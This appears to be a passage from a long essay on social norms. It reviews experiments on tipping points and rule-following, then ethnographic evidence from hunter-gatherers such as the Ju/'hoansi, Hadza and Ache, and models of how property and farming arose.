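Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, used the naming game to study how conventions change. They recruited 194 people and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had settled on a name, they added a minority of confederates, people working for the experimenters, who entered the same alternative name in every remaining round.

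In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the population, the convention survived, and an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name in the final round. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the other players adopted the new name, and in one group with 31% confederates, all of them did. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name took over only in the group with more.

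The threshold comes mainly from how people use their memories. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the data, a player looks back over roughly her last 12 encounters and enters whichever name gives her the best chance of matching. If a quarter of the population always uses the new name, she meets it about three times in 12 and has no reason to change. By chance, however, she can meet it often enough to switch. The probability that at least 7 of her last 12 partners used the new name is about 1.4% at any given moment, compared with about 0.07% for a minority of 15%. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for the rest, so more of them switch. If the minority is too small, players who switch keep meeting people who use the old name and go back to it before anyone else switches.

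A different design would therefore produce a different threshold. If players remembered only four encounters, a minority of 25% would account for at least three of the four about 5% of the time, so a smaller minority could succeed. The model predicts a lower threshold for memories shorter than five encounters, and one still well below half for memories of more than 100. The experiment also made change easy because the new name was exactly as good as the old one, the old one was only minutes old, and nobody could scold a player for using the new name. Adding a bias towards the old name raised the predicted threshold only slightly, but that bias did not represent neighbours who punish deviation.

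The break at 25% is also cleaner than the model predicts. The model puts the tipping point at 24.3% in large populations over long periods, but anywhere between 20% and 30% in sessions as short as these. Centola and colleagues add in their supplement that the time left for the confederates varied between trials. They do not regard 25% as a universal figure. Earlier simulations had suggested 10%, and observers of women's entry into male-dominated organisations had suggested 30% or even 40%.

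The confederates could succeed even though nobody preferred the name they promoted. Many real conventions, however, come under pressure because people's preferences change. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied this case by gradually shifting preferences, so that players had to weigh the benefit of abandoning the norm against the loss from acting differently from others. A threshold model, which assumes that a person's willingness to deviate depends on how many others have already deviated, correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of the experimental societies. People who started a change tended to tolerate risk more and to dislike conformity more. When players could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, which kept some harmful norms in place.

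### Obeying a pointless rule alone

In all of these games, people have a reason to do what others do. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) removed that reason in *Why people follow rules*. They studied about 14,000 people across four series of experiments, nearly all of them Americans working online.

Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth a dollar, and lost one unit every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. The instructions stated that people would earn most by moving as fast as possible and that the rule was to wait for green. Nobody enforced the rule, jumping the light harmed no one, and waiting cost participants about half of what they could have earned.

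Of 4,970 people who went straight into the task, 70% waited. Another 2,762 first answered questions about how waiting would affect their earnings, and 58% of them waited. Inattention or habit probably explains some of the gap, but is unlikely to explain the rest of the obedience. Associations with real traffic lights are also unlikely to explain it, because 60% waited in an abstract version with a grey area and a cross.

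To find out how far expectations explained why people waited at the light, Gächter and colleagues asked new participants whether they would wait in each of five scenarios. These varied the empirical expectation, or how many other people waited, from at most a fifth to more than four-fifths. A separate group considered scenarios that varied the normative expectation, or how many people disapproved of jumping the light.

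| | Scenarios about what others do | Scenarios about what others disapprove of |
|---|---|---|
| **Always wait** | 20% | 19% |
| **Never wait** | 34% | 29% |
| **Wait once the share of others is high enough** | 31% | 30% |
| **No consistent pattern** | 15% | 22% |

Overall, the share who waited rose from 28% when hardly anyone else waited to 56% when nearly everyone did. Disapproval had a slightly smaller effect, raising the share from 35% to 56%.

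Seeing other people break the rule had a similar effect. When participants repeated the task alone, 77% waited, compared with 55% when they could see six others on the screen all jumping the light. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker lowered obedience by about eight percentage points, while peers who all waited barely raised it. People already expected most others to wait, so they may have learned little from seeing a peer obey. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule-Following*, likewise found that examples of rule-breaking lead to more rule-breaking.

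Other motives increased rule-following less than one might expect. In a further experiment, 55% of participants waited at the red light in the basic task. When jumping the light also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited. A 10% chance of losing all their earnings for jumping the light made almost no further difference, while a 90% chance raised the share who waited to 78%.

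### Do norms rest on expectations alone?

According to Gächter and colleagues, people who always waited did so out of respect for rules as such. They put this group at about 23% when they pool the original scenarios with a replication. They treat the figure as a lower bound on respect for rules because people who respond to expectations may also respect the rule.

The share who ignore expectations completely may be smaller than the share counted as unconditional. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so someone who would wait even if nobody else did might still care whether others disapproved, and would still be counted as unconditional. An experimenter also stated the rule, so some participants may have been deferring to authority. Gächter and colleagues reply that a rule is by nature a demand, and that they wanted to study how people respond to it. That is a good answer for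 laws and instructions, but less so for most social norms, which nobody in charge announces.

The result is consistent with Bicchieri's definition, because people who would wait regardless of expectations are not following a social norm in her sense. But it is evidence against the stronger claim that only expectations sustain rule-following. If that were true, hardly anybody would have waited in the scenario where hardly anybody else did.

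People who obey unconditionally could have a disproportionate influence. They resemble the confederates in the naming game, except that they defend the existing rule, and they give conditional followers an example to follow when others start breaking it. However, at least as many people in the experiment never waited, and seeing others break the rule changed people's behaviour more than seeing others follow it.

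### Do norms improve predictions of other people?

Few experiments directly test whether norms make people's beliefs about others more accurate. Most record whether people coordinate, or what they believe about others, but do not compare the accuracy of those beliefs in groups with and without a norm.

In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, Jackson and Xing (2014) had online players in India and the United States choose one of three ways to divide money with a partner: 30 cents each, 20 for one player and 50 for the other, or the reverse. If the two partners chose differently, both got nothing. Most players chose the equal split, but players in India were more likely to choose an unequal one, sometimes even when it left them with only 20 cents.

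Players also predicted what others would do. They predicted the choices of people from their own country more accurately, and they matched those choices more often and earned more. When paired with foreigners, players tended to assume that the other person would play as people did at home, and this misled them. A shared culture was therefore associated with better predictions, as the prediction view implies. But Jackson and Xing could not randomly assign people to countries, and compatriots also share things other than norms, such as a language and similar experiences with money.

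Gächter and colleagues paid 95 people who had never done the traffic-light task to guess how many earlier participants had waited. The median guess was 60%, close to the 58% who had waited after answering the questions about earnings. So people can forecast fairly well how many others will follow a rule they have only just encountered.

That is much less useful for predicting a particular person. The same problem arose with the hunters who fought two times out of three. Without a stated rule, nearly everyone would presumably have gone straight through the light to save money, so guessing that any one person would do so would almost always have been right. With the rule, the best guess about an individual is wrong about four times in ten. A norm that most people follow but many break can therefore make individuals harder to predict, if self-interest would otherwise have led them all to act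 the same way. Norms should help most where people would otherwise behave in many different ways, as they did when they first had to name a face.

Some experiments test how well people predict others' judgements. In a method introduced by Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber in 2013, participants rate how appropriate an action is and earn money if their rating matches other people's. They should therefore report what they take to be the shared norm rather than their own opinion. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2022), in *The coordinating power of social norms*, tested this with more than 3,000 people by adding other salient answers that participants could have used to match. The method still worked, especially where people had clear expectations about what was appropriate. Clear norms can evidently help strangers predict each other's judgements, though this is different from predicting each other's behaviour.

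Other work shows that beliefs about others affect behaviour, but not that norms make those beliefs accurate. In *From social information to social norms*, Goeschl and colleagues (2018) changed what people heard about others' donations. This changed what people believed others gave, which in turn changed what they gave themselves.

A direct test would give some randomly chosen groups time to develop a norm and keep others from developing one. Members would then bet on what a particular stranger from their group would do, including in a situation slightly different from any they had seen. The new situation is important because people who have only memorised a name for one face may have learned nothing that helps them with another face.

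### From one session to many generations

Players in these games already have a language, a stock of names and years of experience with queues and traffic lights. The experiments can therefore show that players create a new convention without a leader, but not how people without any conventions would have created their first. Most sessions also end within an hour or so, so players don't have to live with partners they have let down or teach the convention to children.

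Experimenters can imitate generations by replacing the members of a group one at a time. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell had people in a dark room judge how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary but appeared to drift because the room was dark. Confederates gave greatly exaggerated estimates, and newcomers gradually took their places. The exaggeration outlasted the last confederate by four or five generations of participants, then faded towards what people report without such influence.

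That tradition had no sanctions behind it and benefited nobody, and every newcomer could look at the light himself. In contrast, neighbours enforce a taboo on bright feathers, and a rule about cooking maize concerns effects that no single cook can observe. Either norm might last far longer, but finding out requires evidence from societies in which people grow up with it.

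## What studies of hunter-gatherers show

Hunter-gatherers, or foragers, live mainly by hunting, fishing and collecting wild food. Most groups that anthropologists have studied had no police, courts or written laws of their own, so any order they kept depended largely on norms. Humans have lived as foragers for 95% of our species' history, according to *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure* (Hill, Walker and colleagues, 2011). If norms matter largely because they make people predictable, foragers should be able to tell from their norms what to expect of others when food, shelter or safety depends on it.

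### Hundreds of acquaintances

In the 32 foraging societies that Hill and colleagues analysed, the average person lived in a band with about 28 adults, and most members of a band were genetically unrelated. Bands also change often. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) report in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that forager families move camp every 16 days on average, ranging from every 6 days among the Ache of Paraguay to every 63 among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari. If foragers instead spent their lives among a few close relatives, they would know everyone's habits and would hardly need norms to predict one another.

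In *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues estimated how many people a forager deals with. They asked Ache and Hadza adults whether randomly chosen adults of the same sex from across their population had shared meat with them, slept in their camp or hunted with them. The Ache described the years before 1970, when they still lived in the forest, and 87% of the pairs had shared meat. The Hadza described the previous seven years, and 26% of the pairs had. From these answers, they calculated that a Hadza man talks with about 427 other Hadza men in his lifetime and hunts with about 303. By comparison, a male chimpanzee interacts with about 21 other adult males.

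Many of these contacts are brief and rare. In a given year, a Hadza adult has about a 5% chance of sharing meat with any particular other adult, which works out to about once every 20 years on average. That is too seldom to learn from experience how that person divides an animal. Still, when Hill's team showed Hadza photographs of these people, 72% of men and 60% of women could name them, and most of the others knew something about them. Foragers therefore mainly have to predict the behaviour of acquaintances they seldom see, and both gossip and norms can help with that. The interviews measured only contact, so they show that reliable expectations would have been useful to foragers, but not that foragers had them.

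### Who shares out the meat

Among the Ju/'hoansi, the meat of a large animal belongs to the owner of the first arrow that struck it effectively, a rule the anthropologist Lorna Marshall described in 1961. Hunters often carry arrows that others have lent or given them, so the owner may have spent the day in camp. The owner hands out large portions, and the people who receive them share with their own relatives, among whom parents-in-law have a particularly strong claim. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner 2005) describes this kind of sharing as waves of giving.

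When hunters return with an antelope, the rule lets people in the camp predict who will divide it and roughly how the meat will reach them, but not how much they will get. Over a longer period, sharing also makes it easier to predict whether there will be anything to eat. Suppose a camp has five hunters, each of whom kills a large animal on one day in ten. A family that ate only its own hunter's meat would have fresh meat on 10% of days. If all five share, every family has fresh meat whenever at least one hunter succeeds, which happens on 41% of days (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>), although each family's portion is smaller.

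Foragers might share meat without any norm, however. In the 1980s Nicholas Blurton Jones proposed that much sharing is tolerated theft. A hunter with more meat than his family can eat gains little by defending the last few kilos from a hungry neighbour, who gains a lot by taking them, so the hunter lets them go. Kristen Hawkes suggested in 1991 that hunters share widely to show off, because generosity with big game wins them attention and allies. *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation* (Glowacki and Lew-Levy, 2022) cites evidence for a third explanation, that reciprocity strongly influences food sharing among the Hadza, the Ache and many others.

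All three explanations probably account for part of why people give, but they do less to explain why a particular person should do the giving. If the Ju/'hoansi merely tolerated theft, it is unclear why a successful hunter would let somebody who stayed at home take charge of the carcass because they owned the arrow. Wiessner adds that the Ju/'hoansi share routinely, whereas people in some other forager societies have to demand their share. Tolerated theft may fit those societies better.

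Showing off is also risky among the Ju/'hoansi, who mock people for acting like a "big shot". But good hunters gain from their reputation, and people who regularly produce little have fewer chances to marry and fewer exchange partners. A man can therefore benefit from being known as a good hunter as long as he doesn't boast. The arrow rule may help him, because it often means that someone else is seen giving out the meat.

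People sometimes break the rules about meat. Wiessner describes a group of families that had recently moved to the village of Xamsa. When one of their men brought down a big animal, he shared it with just one of the villagers who had taken them in. Resentment grew over several months, until the newcomers left and built their own village 9 km away. Relations then improved. Such breaches limit how well anyone can predict how a particular animal will be divided, but the villagers' resentment shows that they had a definite expectation about how the meat should be shared.

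### Names, gifts and distant camps

Sharing meat within a camp depends on knowing how everyone is related, but a visitor from far away may have no relatives there. Marshall and a later anthropologist, Richard Lee, described how the Ju/'hoansi treat a shared name as a kind of kinship. A man who meets a stranger with his brother's name can call him "brother" and treat him as one. Shared names are common because the Ju/'hoansi use only a few dozen personal names and name children after older relatives.

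The Ju/'hoansi joke freely with some kinds of relative and treat others with reserve, so once two people have settled on a kin term, each knows which manner to expect. When names and family ties suggest different terms for the same pair, the older person chooses, so age settles the matter much as order of arrival settles who gets a carcass.

The Ache create similar ties through ritual. They have special terms for the person who cut a baby's umbilical cord, the one who washed the newborn and the one who held it, and each term implies duties of mutual support. Just under 20% of the Ache pairs in the interviews had such a tie. Some Hadza take part together in a sacred dance and meat meal called *epeme*, though they have no named ritual partners. In both groups, ritual ties generally predicted contact better than close genetic kinship did.

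Hill and colleagues infer that ritual ties led to more contact among the Ache, because most of the ties began at birth or puberty and the interviews asked about contact in adulthood. Adult friendship therefore can't have caused those ties. But parents may have chosen ritual partners for their children from families they already saw often, and those children might have met frequently even without the ritual.

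*Hxaro* is a Ju/'hoansi system of gift partnerships. One partner gives the other something, such as beads, and receives a different gift later, often much later. According to Migliano and Vinicius, a person may have up to 15 partners, some of them 100 miles away, and about 70% of people's possessions come from these exchanges.

The welcome that comes with the gifts matters more than the gifts themselves. When food ran short in the drier months, families could stay with partners whose land had more. Wiessner describes people using these ties in the late 1970s, when up to nine hundred Ju/'hoansi had settled around a government centre at Tjum!kui in what is now Namibia. As drunkenness and violence there became intolerable, some left to stay with relatives in Botswana for months at a time.

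A *hxaro* partner can expect his partner to take him in, even though he cannot predict what the next gift will be or when it will come. A steady exchange of gifts regularly shows him that he can still rely on this. The gifts carry information much as silly rules do in the model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, because small exchanges let people check on a relationship before they badly need it. The comparison is loose, since beads are valuable and a late gift is not a violation. People seem to find the system dependable, as Wiessner recorded only one conflict over *hxaro* in the conversations she studied.

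Rights to land caused more trouble. The San, the wider group of peoples to which the Ju/'hoansi belong, may forage wherever their parents, spouse or parents-in-law have rights. Many people therefore have some claim to any given area, and they cannot predict from the rule alone whom the current occupants will welcome. In 1974 two groups withdrew to their summer lands and hinted that they did not want visitors. The people left behind repeatedly recited genealogies to show that their own claims were at least as good. One group's leader came back briefly and invited others to join him. The other group stayed away, and some of its critics moved onto the disputed land for a few weeks. The tension lasted for several years.

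Both sides in this dispute appealed to descent and past use of the land. They knew from the norm which arguments would count, much as people do from a legal code, but not who would win.

### Hunting a whale together

Joint hunts require people to predict what others will do before there is meat to divide. The best-known study is of Lamalera, an Indonesian village whose people hunt sperm whales from small wooden boats. They are settled subsistence hunters, not nomadic foragers. Michael Alvard and David Nolin argued in 2002 that the villagers face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. A whale feeds many people but takes a full crew to catch. A man can fish alone instead, but he does better to join the crew if he expects enough others to turn up.

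The villagers divide each whale by detailed rules, with shares for the crew, members of the group that owns the boat, and craftsmen such as the boat's carpenter. Alvard and Nolin argued that these rules help the men coordinate by assuring each of them that hunting will be worth his while.

Suppose, using made-up payoffs, that a man gets 2 by fishing alone, 5 from a whale hunt with a full crew, and nothing if he turns up for the hunt but too few others do. He should turn up if the chance of a full crew is above 40%, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. Now suppose there is no rule for dividing the whale, and he is as likely to get 1 as 5 from a successful hunt. He then expects only 3 from a full crew, so he should turn up only if the chance of getting one is above two-thirds. Others will make the same calculation, so uncertainty about the division can prevent the hunt even though everyone would prefer to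 take part.

The rules therefore prevent fights over the carcass and make it easier to predict before dawn who will be at the boat. However, the study does not show that the rules arose for either reason. Whaling may have survived at Lamalera because the village already had strong kin groups that could own boats and settle disputes.

Researchers disagree about how common hunts on this scale were among foragers. Glowacki and Lew-Levy cite evidence of communal hunts that drove animals using lines of barriers, which were dozens of kilometres long and took hundreds of people to build. Migliano and Vinicius (2024), in *Hunter-Gatherer Sociality and the Origins of Human Normative Thinking*, call large joint activities surprisingly rare among living foragers, citing a San net hunt with up to 70 people as an example of such an activity. They also note that the archaeological evidence for large joint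 activities is relatively recent. Both could be right, because foragers who now live in small populations surrounded by farmers may no longer have the people, herds or land for the hunts their ancestors held.

### Teaching children what to expect

Forager children start learning these norms very young. Glowacki and Lew-Levy describe San parents who encourage eight-month-old babies for handing objects to others. Nayaka parents in India send children to other households with plates to distribute. Inuit parents describe a situation in which someone behaves badly and ask the child to resolve it. Aka children in Central Africa say that if they refuse to look after a baby, their parents may withhold food, hit them, insult them or gossip about them.

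The evidence from San babies fits Heyes's view that children first learn to share because people reward them for it, but it is also compatible with an innate norm psychology. Experiments in eight societies found that children's generosity matched that of local adults by middle childhood, which is about when Heyes thinks children begin to grasp rules in the full sense.

People also learn from stories. Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, asked three elders among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, for stories they normally tell children and each other. The elders told four over three nights. In one, the sun and the moon fight over who should light the sky, find they are equally strong, and agree to take turns. In another, a monkey leads the other animals in killing a giant. The monkey's friends congratulate him, then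 remind him that an eagle could still eat him.

Smith and colleagues also classified 89 stories from seven forager societies by subject. About 70% dealt with social behaviour, such as cooperation, relations between the sexes and the punishment of wrongdoers. The next most common subject, natural phenomena, appeared in 39% (a story could have more than one subject). The figure for social behaviour may be too high because ethnographers choose which stories to write down, and Smith and colleagues specifically looked for stories about social norms when they compared the Agta with other groups.

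Studies of hunter-gatherers suggest that stories help people coordinate by making norms common knowledge. A story told to a whole camp can do this because everyone who hears it can see who else is listening. Binmore thought large societies hardly ever have public events of this kind, but a camp of fifty people can have one every night.

The evidence that stories have this effect is indirect. In 18 Agta camps, Smith and colleagues asked people to name the best storytellers and gave 290 adults tokens worth rice, which they could keep or give to others in the camp. People gave more in camps with more highly regarded storytellers. When the average adult's share of the nominations was one percentage point higher, people gave away about 2.2 percentage points more of their tokens. But a friendly camp might both share more and tell more stories. The game also measured generosity, not whether people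 knew what others would do. A better test would measure whether people who have heard the same stories can predict one another's choices.

The Agta valued good storytellers. Skilled storytellers' odds of being chosen as someone to live with were about twice those of other people, and storytelling skill was more strongly associated with being chosen than skill in hunting or fishing. Skilled storytellers also had about half a child more on average. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that people may like storytellers for other reasons, including their knowledge of plants and places or the pleasure of a good story.

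### Enforcement by conversation

The Agta stories describe in general terms how people ought to behave. To find out what happens when somebody doesn't, Wiessner took notes on 308 group conversations among the Ju/'hoansi in 1974 and 1996–97. Criticism came up in 56% of them and praise in 7%, and only one conversation included praise for generosity. Wiessner explains that thanking someone for meat implies that the gift was special and may create a debt, whereas people want to be able to take sharing for granted.

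The table shows what people criticised and whether one person or a group of at least three did so. One conversation could involve several issues.

| Issue | Times raised | By one person | By a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neglect of kin** | 43 | 31 | 12 |
| **Repeated stinginess, greed or laziness** | 32 | 5 | 27 |
| **Acting like a big shot** | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| **Making trouble** | 27 | 6 | 21 |
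| **Keeping apart from others** | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| **Land and politics** | 22 | 1 | 21 |
| **Drunkenness** | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| **Inappropriate sexual behaviour** | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| **Jealousy over possessions** | 15 | 7 | 8 |

Stinginess, greed and laziness made up only 14% of the issues that drew criticism, and people largely left the habitually lazy alone. This counts against the simplest version of the view that norms exist mainly to stop free-riding, since free-riders should then attract most of the criticism. However, the categories overlap. A family that builds its huts away from the village is also withdrawing from sharing, and so is someone who neglects a parent.

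People usually complained alone about neglectful relatives. Others told Wiessner they hesitated to join in because they "do not know their hearts", meaning they could not tell why the person had failed to give. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model have the same difficulty, since neither can judge whether the other has a real grievance. Groups mostly criticised behaviour that everyone could see, such as drunkenness, boasting or living apart.

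The sanctions followed a recognisable order. People first joked about or imitated an offender, who understood that harsher treatment would follow if he took no notice. They then complained openly, and after that they refused to share. In 1974 one of the few men who owned cattle at the settlement of /Kae/kae listened in silence as people accused him of acting like a big shot and not sharing meat. He then said that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and shared the meat widely. He evidently foresaw that harsher sanctions would follow if he did nothing.

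Newcomers could learn from these exchanges too. About seven adults took part in a typical group criticism, children were always there, and a third of the groups included visitors. In 69% of cases the offender was present or within earshot. This criticism was therefore much more visible than the gossip and withheld invitations that make it hard to learn from sanctions in other settings. News of it usually stayed within the camp unless it concerned sex or violence or made a good story.

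Most criticism had little visible effect. When one person complained, the target gave no visible response 63% of the time, compared with 30% when a group complained. Wiessner estimates that only a third of the people who listened in silence later changed their behaviour. The Ju/'hoansi themselves considered about 6% of the accusations pure jealousy, and other people eventually told the complainers to be quiet.

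Wiessner has never seen the Ju/'hoansi punish anyone for failing to punish, which contradicts the assumption in Boyd and Richerson's model that villagers keep a rule going this way. Only 34% of the group criticisms involved everyone present. Some of those who didn't join in kept quiet so that the offender would still have enough friends to stay in the camp. The Ju/'hoansi manage without punishing non-punishers partly because criticising someone is seldom dangerous. Of 124 cases of group punishment, 11 had bad consequences for the punishers, such as months of tension or a break with another group.

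### How mild is punishment elsewhere?

Mockery is a common sanction in other societies too. The review *Punishment* describes Inuit song duels, in which an accuser and the accused took turns ridiculing each other in verse. Among Central African foragers such as the BaYaka, elders make public speeches about problems in the camp and try to persuade people rather than order them about. Migliano and Vinicius see such speeches as a way to enforce rules where people move too often for anyone to keep track of every offender. Like the Icelandic lawspeaker, the elders may also ensure that everyone hears the same account of what counts as wrong.

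But foragers sometimes punish harshly. Even among the Ju/'hoansi, 3% of group punishments ended in brawls, and villagers drove out a family by jointly refusing to share with it. In *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023) looked for punishments of adultery, rape, cowardice in war and violations of religious or food norms. They searched one ethnographic text for each of 131 largely non-industrial societies, including farmers and herders as well as foragers. Physical punishment appeared in 38% of the texts, fines and other material penalties in 35%, execution in 34%, and damage to reputation in only 25%.

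These figures do not show how often people in a society carried out a punishment, since a single mention was enough to count. They also probably understate gossip, which an ethnographer can easily miss. A society may have used punishments that the texts do not mention. Only one text stated that people did not use a particular punishment for a particular offence.

Garfield and colleagues found that damage to reputation was a more common punishment in egalitarian societies and in those that did not store food, which include many mobile foragers. They had expected it to be more common in large, unequal societies, where people have more status to lose. A likely reason for the finding is that people who depend on others for tomorrow's meal risk going hungry if nobody wants them as a partner. If so, a joke can work as a sanction because everybody can predict what losing goodwill would lead to.

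Studies of two groups that do not live by foraging suggest that a stable norm may not need punishment behind it, and that not every penalty is there to support a norm. *A norm about harvest division* reports that the Derung, who are farmers in China, keep to their customary way of dividing a shared harvest because they want to follow tradition, even when they could gain by dividing it differently. Singh and Garfield (2022) conclude that among the Mentawai, horticulturalists in Indonesia, penalties do more to restore cooperation between the two people involved than to enforce norms.

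### Living foragers and the distant past

The way the Ju/'hoansi or the Hadza live is not necessarily how everyone lived during the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Researchers look to such groups for evidence about that period because, as *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* points out, ancient artefacts reveal a good deal about technology but little about social life.

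However, recent history has also shaped living foragers. By the time of Wiessner's first recordings, the Ju/'hoansi of her study area had been in regular contact with herders for at least forty years, and some hunted on horseback. By the 1990s they got about 70% of their subsistence from government rations, wages, craft sales and pensions. After food relief and pensions arrived, complaints about neglected kin became less common and complaints about drunkenness increased, but the way people criticised each other hardly changed. This suggests that a style of enforcement can outlast some of the problems it used to deal with, but twenty years of continuity is not evidence of how people enforced norms in the Pleistocene.

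*Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* finds that the Agta resemble the Ache, the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi in camp size, residence and relatedness. Groups on different continents may have solved similar problems in similar ways. The study also describes these groups as a biased sample. Many live on land too poor for farming, and all have dealings with neighbours who do not forage. Foragers who stored food, stayed in one place or controlled rich fishing grounds were often far less equal.

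Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki took this argument further in 2022, arguing that the small, mobile, egalitarian band is a poor model for societies of the late Pleistocene, which probably also included large, settled and unequal groups, particularly where food was plentiful and reliable. Egalitarian foragers also differ from one another. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) distinguishes strongly egalitarian societies, with formal rules of exchange and strict enforcement, from weakly egalitarian ones, which may have neither.

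This variety makes it harder to say what norms were originally for. Migliano and Vinicius propose that the first human norms coordinated sharing within groups, and that later ones governed exchange between groups. They describe this as speculation, but cite as support obsidian that people in East Africa moved up to 160 km about 200,000 years ago, and ostrich-eggshell beads from 33,000 years ago that closely resemble those in modern *hxaro*. The beads are good evidence that objects travelled between distant groups, but they cannot show whether people who gave them away could count on a place to stay in a dry year.

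## What changed with herding and farming

The families at Xamsa who fell out with their hosts over meat could move away, but people with a planted field and a year's grain in store cannot leave so easily. According to *The economics of early inequality*, almost everyone lived in small mobile foraging bands 15,000 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago there were states in Mesopotamia and Egypt. In between, people in many regions settled in villages, stored food, kept herds and dug canals.

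Foragers such as the Hadza already dealt with hundreds of people. Once people settled down, more of those they dealt with could do them serious harm, and a wrong guess about what others would do had worse consequences. A forager who wrongly expects a share of an antelope misses a meal, but a farmer who wrongly expects her neighbours to leave her seed grain alone may have nothing to plant. Someone upstream whom she has never met can also ruin her crop by taking too much water. If norms are useful partly because they make people predictable, farmers and herders should have needed norms that were clearer, covered more people or were more strictly enforced.

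### Property and the first farmers

Two men among the Batek, foragers in Malaysia, once planted rice in their group's territory. The rest of the group harvested it and felt obliged to share it with everyone, because their norms required sharing any large amount of food. The two men then gave up farming.

Farming is hardly worth the work unless the people who plant a crop can expect to keep it. But private ownership is hard to maintain among foragers, because wild plants and game are scattered and it is often unclear who has a claim to them. So farming and private ownership each seem to require the other to come first. In *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), the economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi simulated groups of early foragers to see how both could have arisen. In the simulations, farming evolved only in groups that recognised private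 property, as Public Radio East's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013) reports, and each then helped the other to spread.

*The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution* (Bowles and Choi, 2016) shows why with a simpler model, which extends the game about the carcass. Sharers split all food equally but fight anyone known for refusing to share. Owners defend whatever they acquired themselves and usually leave other people's food alone, though they sometimes dispute a claim because possession can be ambiguous.

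Suppose two people meet, each with food worth 4, and losing a fight leaves a person 6 worse off, as it did for the hunters. Suppose also that sharers always recognise owners, and that owners dispute half of each other's claims to wild food. The table shows what a person gets on average from both lots of food combined.

| | Partner is a sharer | Partner is an owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharer** | 4 | 0.5 |
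| **Owner** | −1.5 | 1 |

Each type does best among its own kind, so a group of sharers and a group of owners are both stable. A sharer does better by becoming an owner only if more than 92% of the group are owners already. If people dispute only a tenth of claims, the threshold falls to 85%. In a group of ten, nine owners are then enough, instead of all ten.

If a farmer harvests 5 but has to put 2 back into the next crop, she has 3 left, less than the 4 a forager brings home. Among sharers, the farmer keeps half the harvest and still has to replace the seed, so she gets 0.5 from her own food, while a forager gets 2. Among owners, if people dispute half of all claims to wild food but only a tenth of claims to crops, since everyone can see whose field it is, a forager gets 1.5 from her own food and a farmer gets 2.45. Farming becomes worthwhile, even though it produces less, because it is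 clearer who owns the food.

The group is not necessarily better off. With these numbers, owners who farm average 2.4 each, which is more than the 1 they would get from foraging as owners but less than the 4 that sharers get from foraging. The group could get stuck with owning and farming, like the hunters who settled on hares.

Something has to push a group past the threshold. Bowles and Choi suggest that the climate became warmer and less variable about 11,500 years ago, allowing some foragers to settle beside rich, concentrated resources such as fisheries. Houses, stores and fishing gear are easier to claim than wandering game, so property could have come before farming. In small groups, a few people departing from custom could then have been enough to cross the threshold. Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015), in *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property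 rights*, re-examined the 2013 model and also found that farming did not have to be more productive to take hold.

Bowles and Choi accept that chance is a less convincing explanation for villages of several hundred people. They suggest that people there may have discussed the rules and changed them together. Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) give negotiation a larger role and propose that the human ability to agree on new rules was a major cause of the move to large societies.

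### What archaeology can show about ownership

Bowles and Choi use several kinds of evidence to argue that farming did not replace foraging by being more productive. Across 15 crops similar to the first cultivated ones, farmers got on average 63% as many calories per hour of work as five foraging populations did. In the Levant, the population was stable or falling for nearly eight centuries before farming began, so population growth did not force people into it. However, the crop figures come mostly from twentieth-century farmers with simple tools and may be a poor guide to what the first farmers harvested.

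Small-scale societies tend to be either mainly foragers or mainly farmers. Of 870 that ethnographers described, mostly around the middle of the twentieth century, 23% got at most 15% of their food from crops and herds, and another 23% got at least 85%. Only 21% got between 35% and 65%. We would expect this pattern if mixed arrangements were unstable. But most farming societies inherited farming from ancestors or neighbours, so the pattern is weak evidence of how the first ones began.

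Evidence of property itself is more indirect. At Huaca Prieta on the coast of Peru, people fished with nets and floats before they added lima beans and avocados to their diet. Bowles and Choi think families probably owned the gear and later applied the same rules to crops and trees. Early farming sites elsewhere have private stores, but a grain bin inside a house shows only where a family kept its grain, not whether a hungry neighbour could claim some. Ian Kuijt, an anthropologist who studies the origins of agriculture, told Public Radio East that the challenge is to work out who owned the property.

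In *Property Rights and Civilizational Development at the Dawn of History*, Janus and Lim (2024) report support for a link between property rights and early civilisation in data on more than 400 polities from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. Much of this evidence therefore concerns societies that had long been farming. *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* proposes instead that growing groups had more conflicts over food and took up farming where it best reconciled individual control with cooperation. In both accounts, the benefit of farming is less conflict rather than more food, but they differ on whether growing groups started the process.

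### Water and pests in Bali

A farmer can know who owns each field without knowing when her neighbours will flood theirs. On the Indonesian island of Bali, farmers have grown rice on irrigated terraces for about a thousand years. Those who share a water source belong to an association called a *subak*. If everyone plants at the same time, the farmers downstream may run short of water, but if they plant at different times, insects, rats and diseases can keep moving to fields where rice is still growing. Pests destroy about 1% of the crop when farmers harvest together, but can destroy more than half when fields are never empty at the same time.

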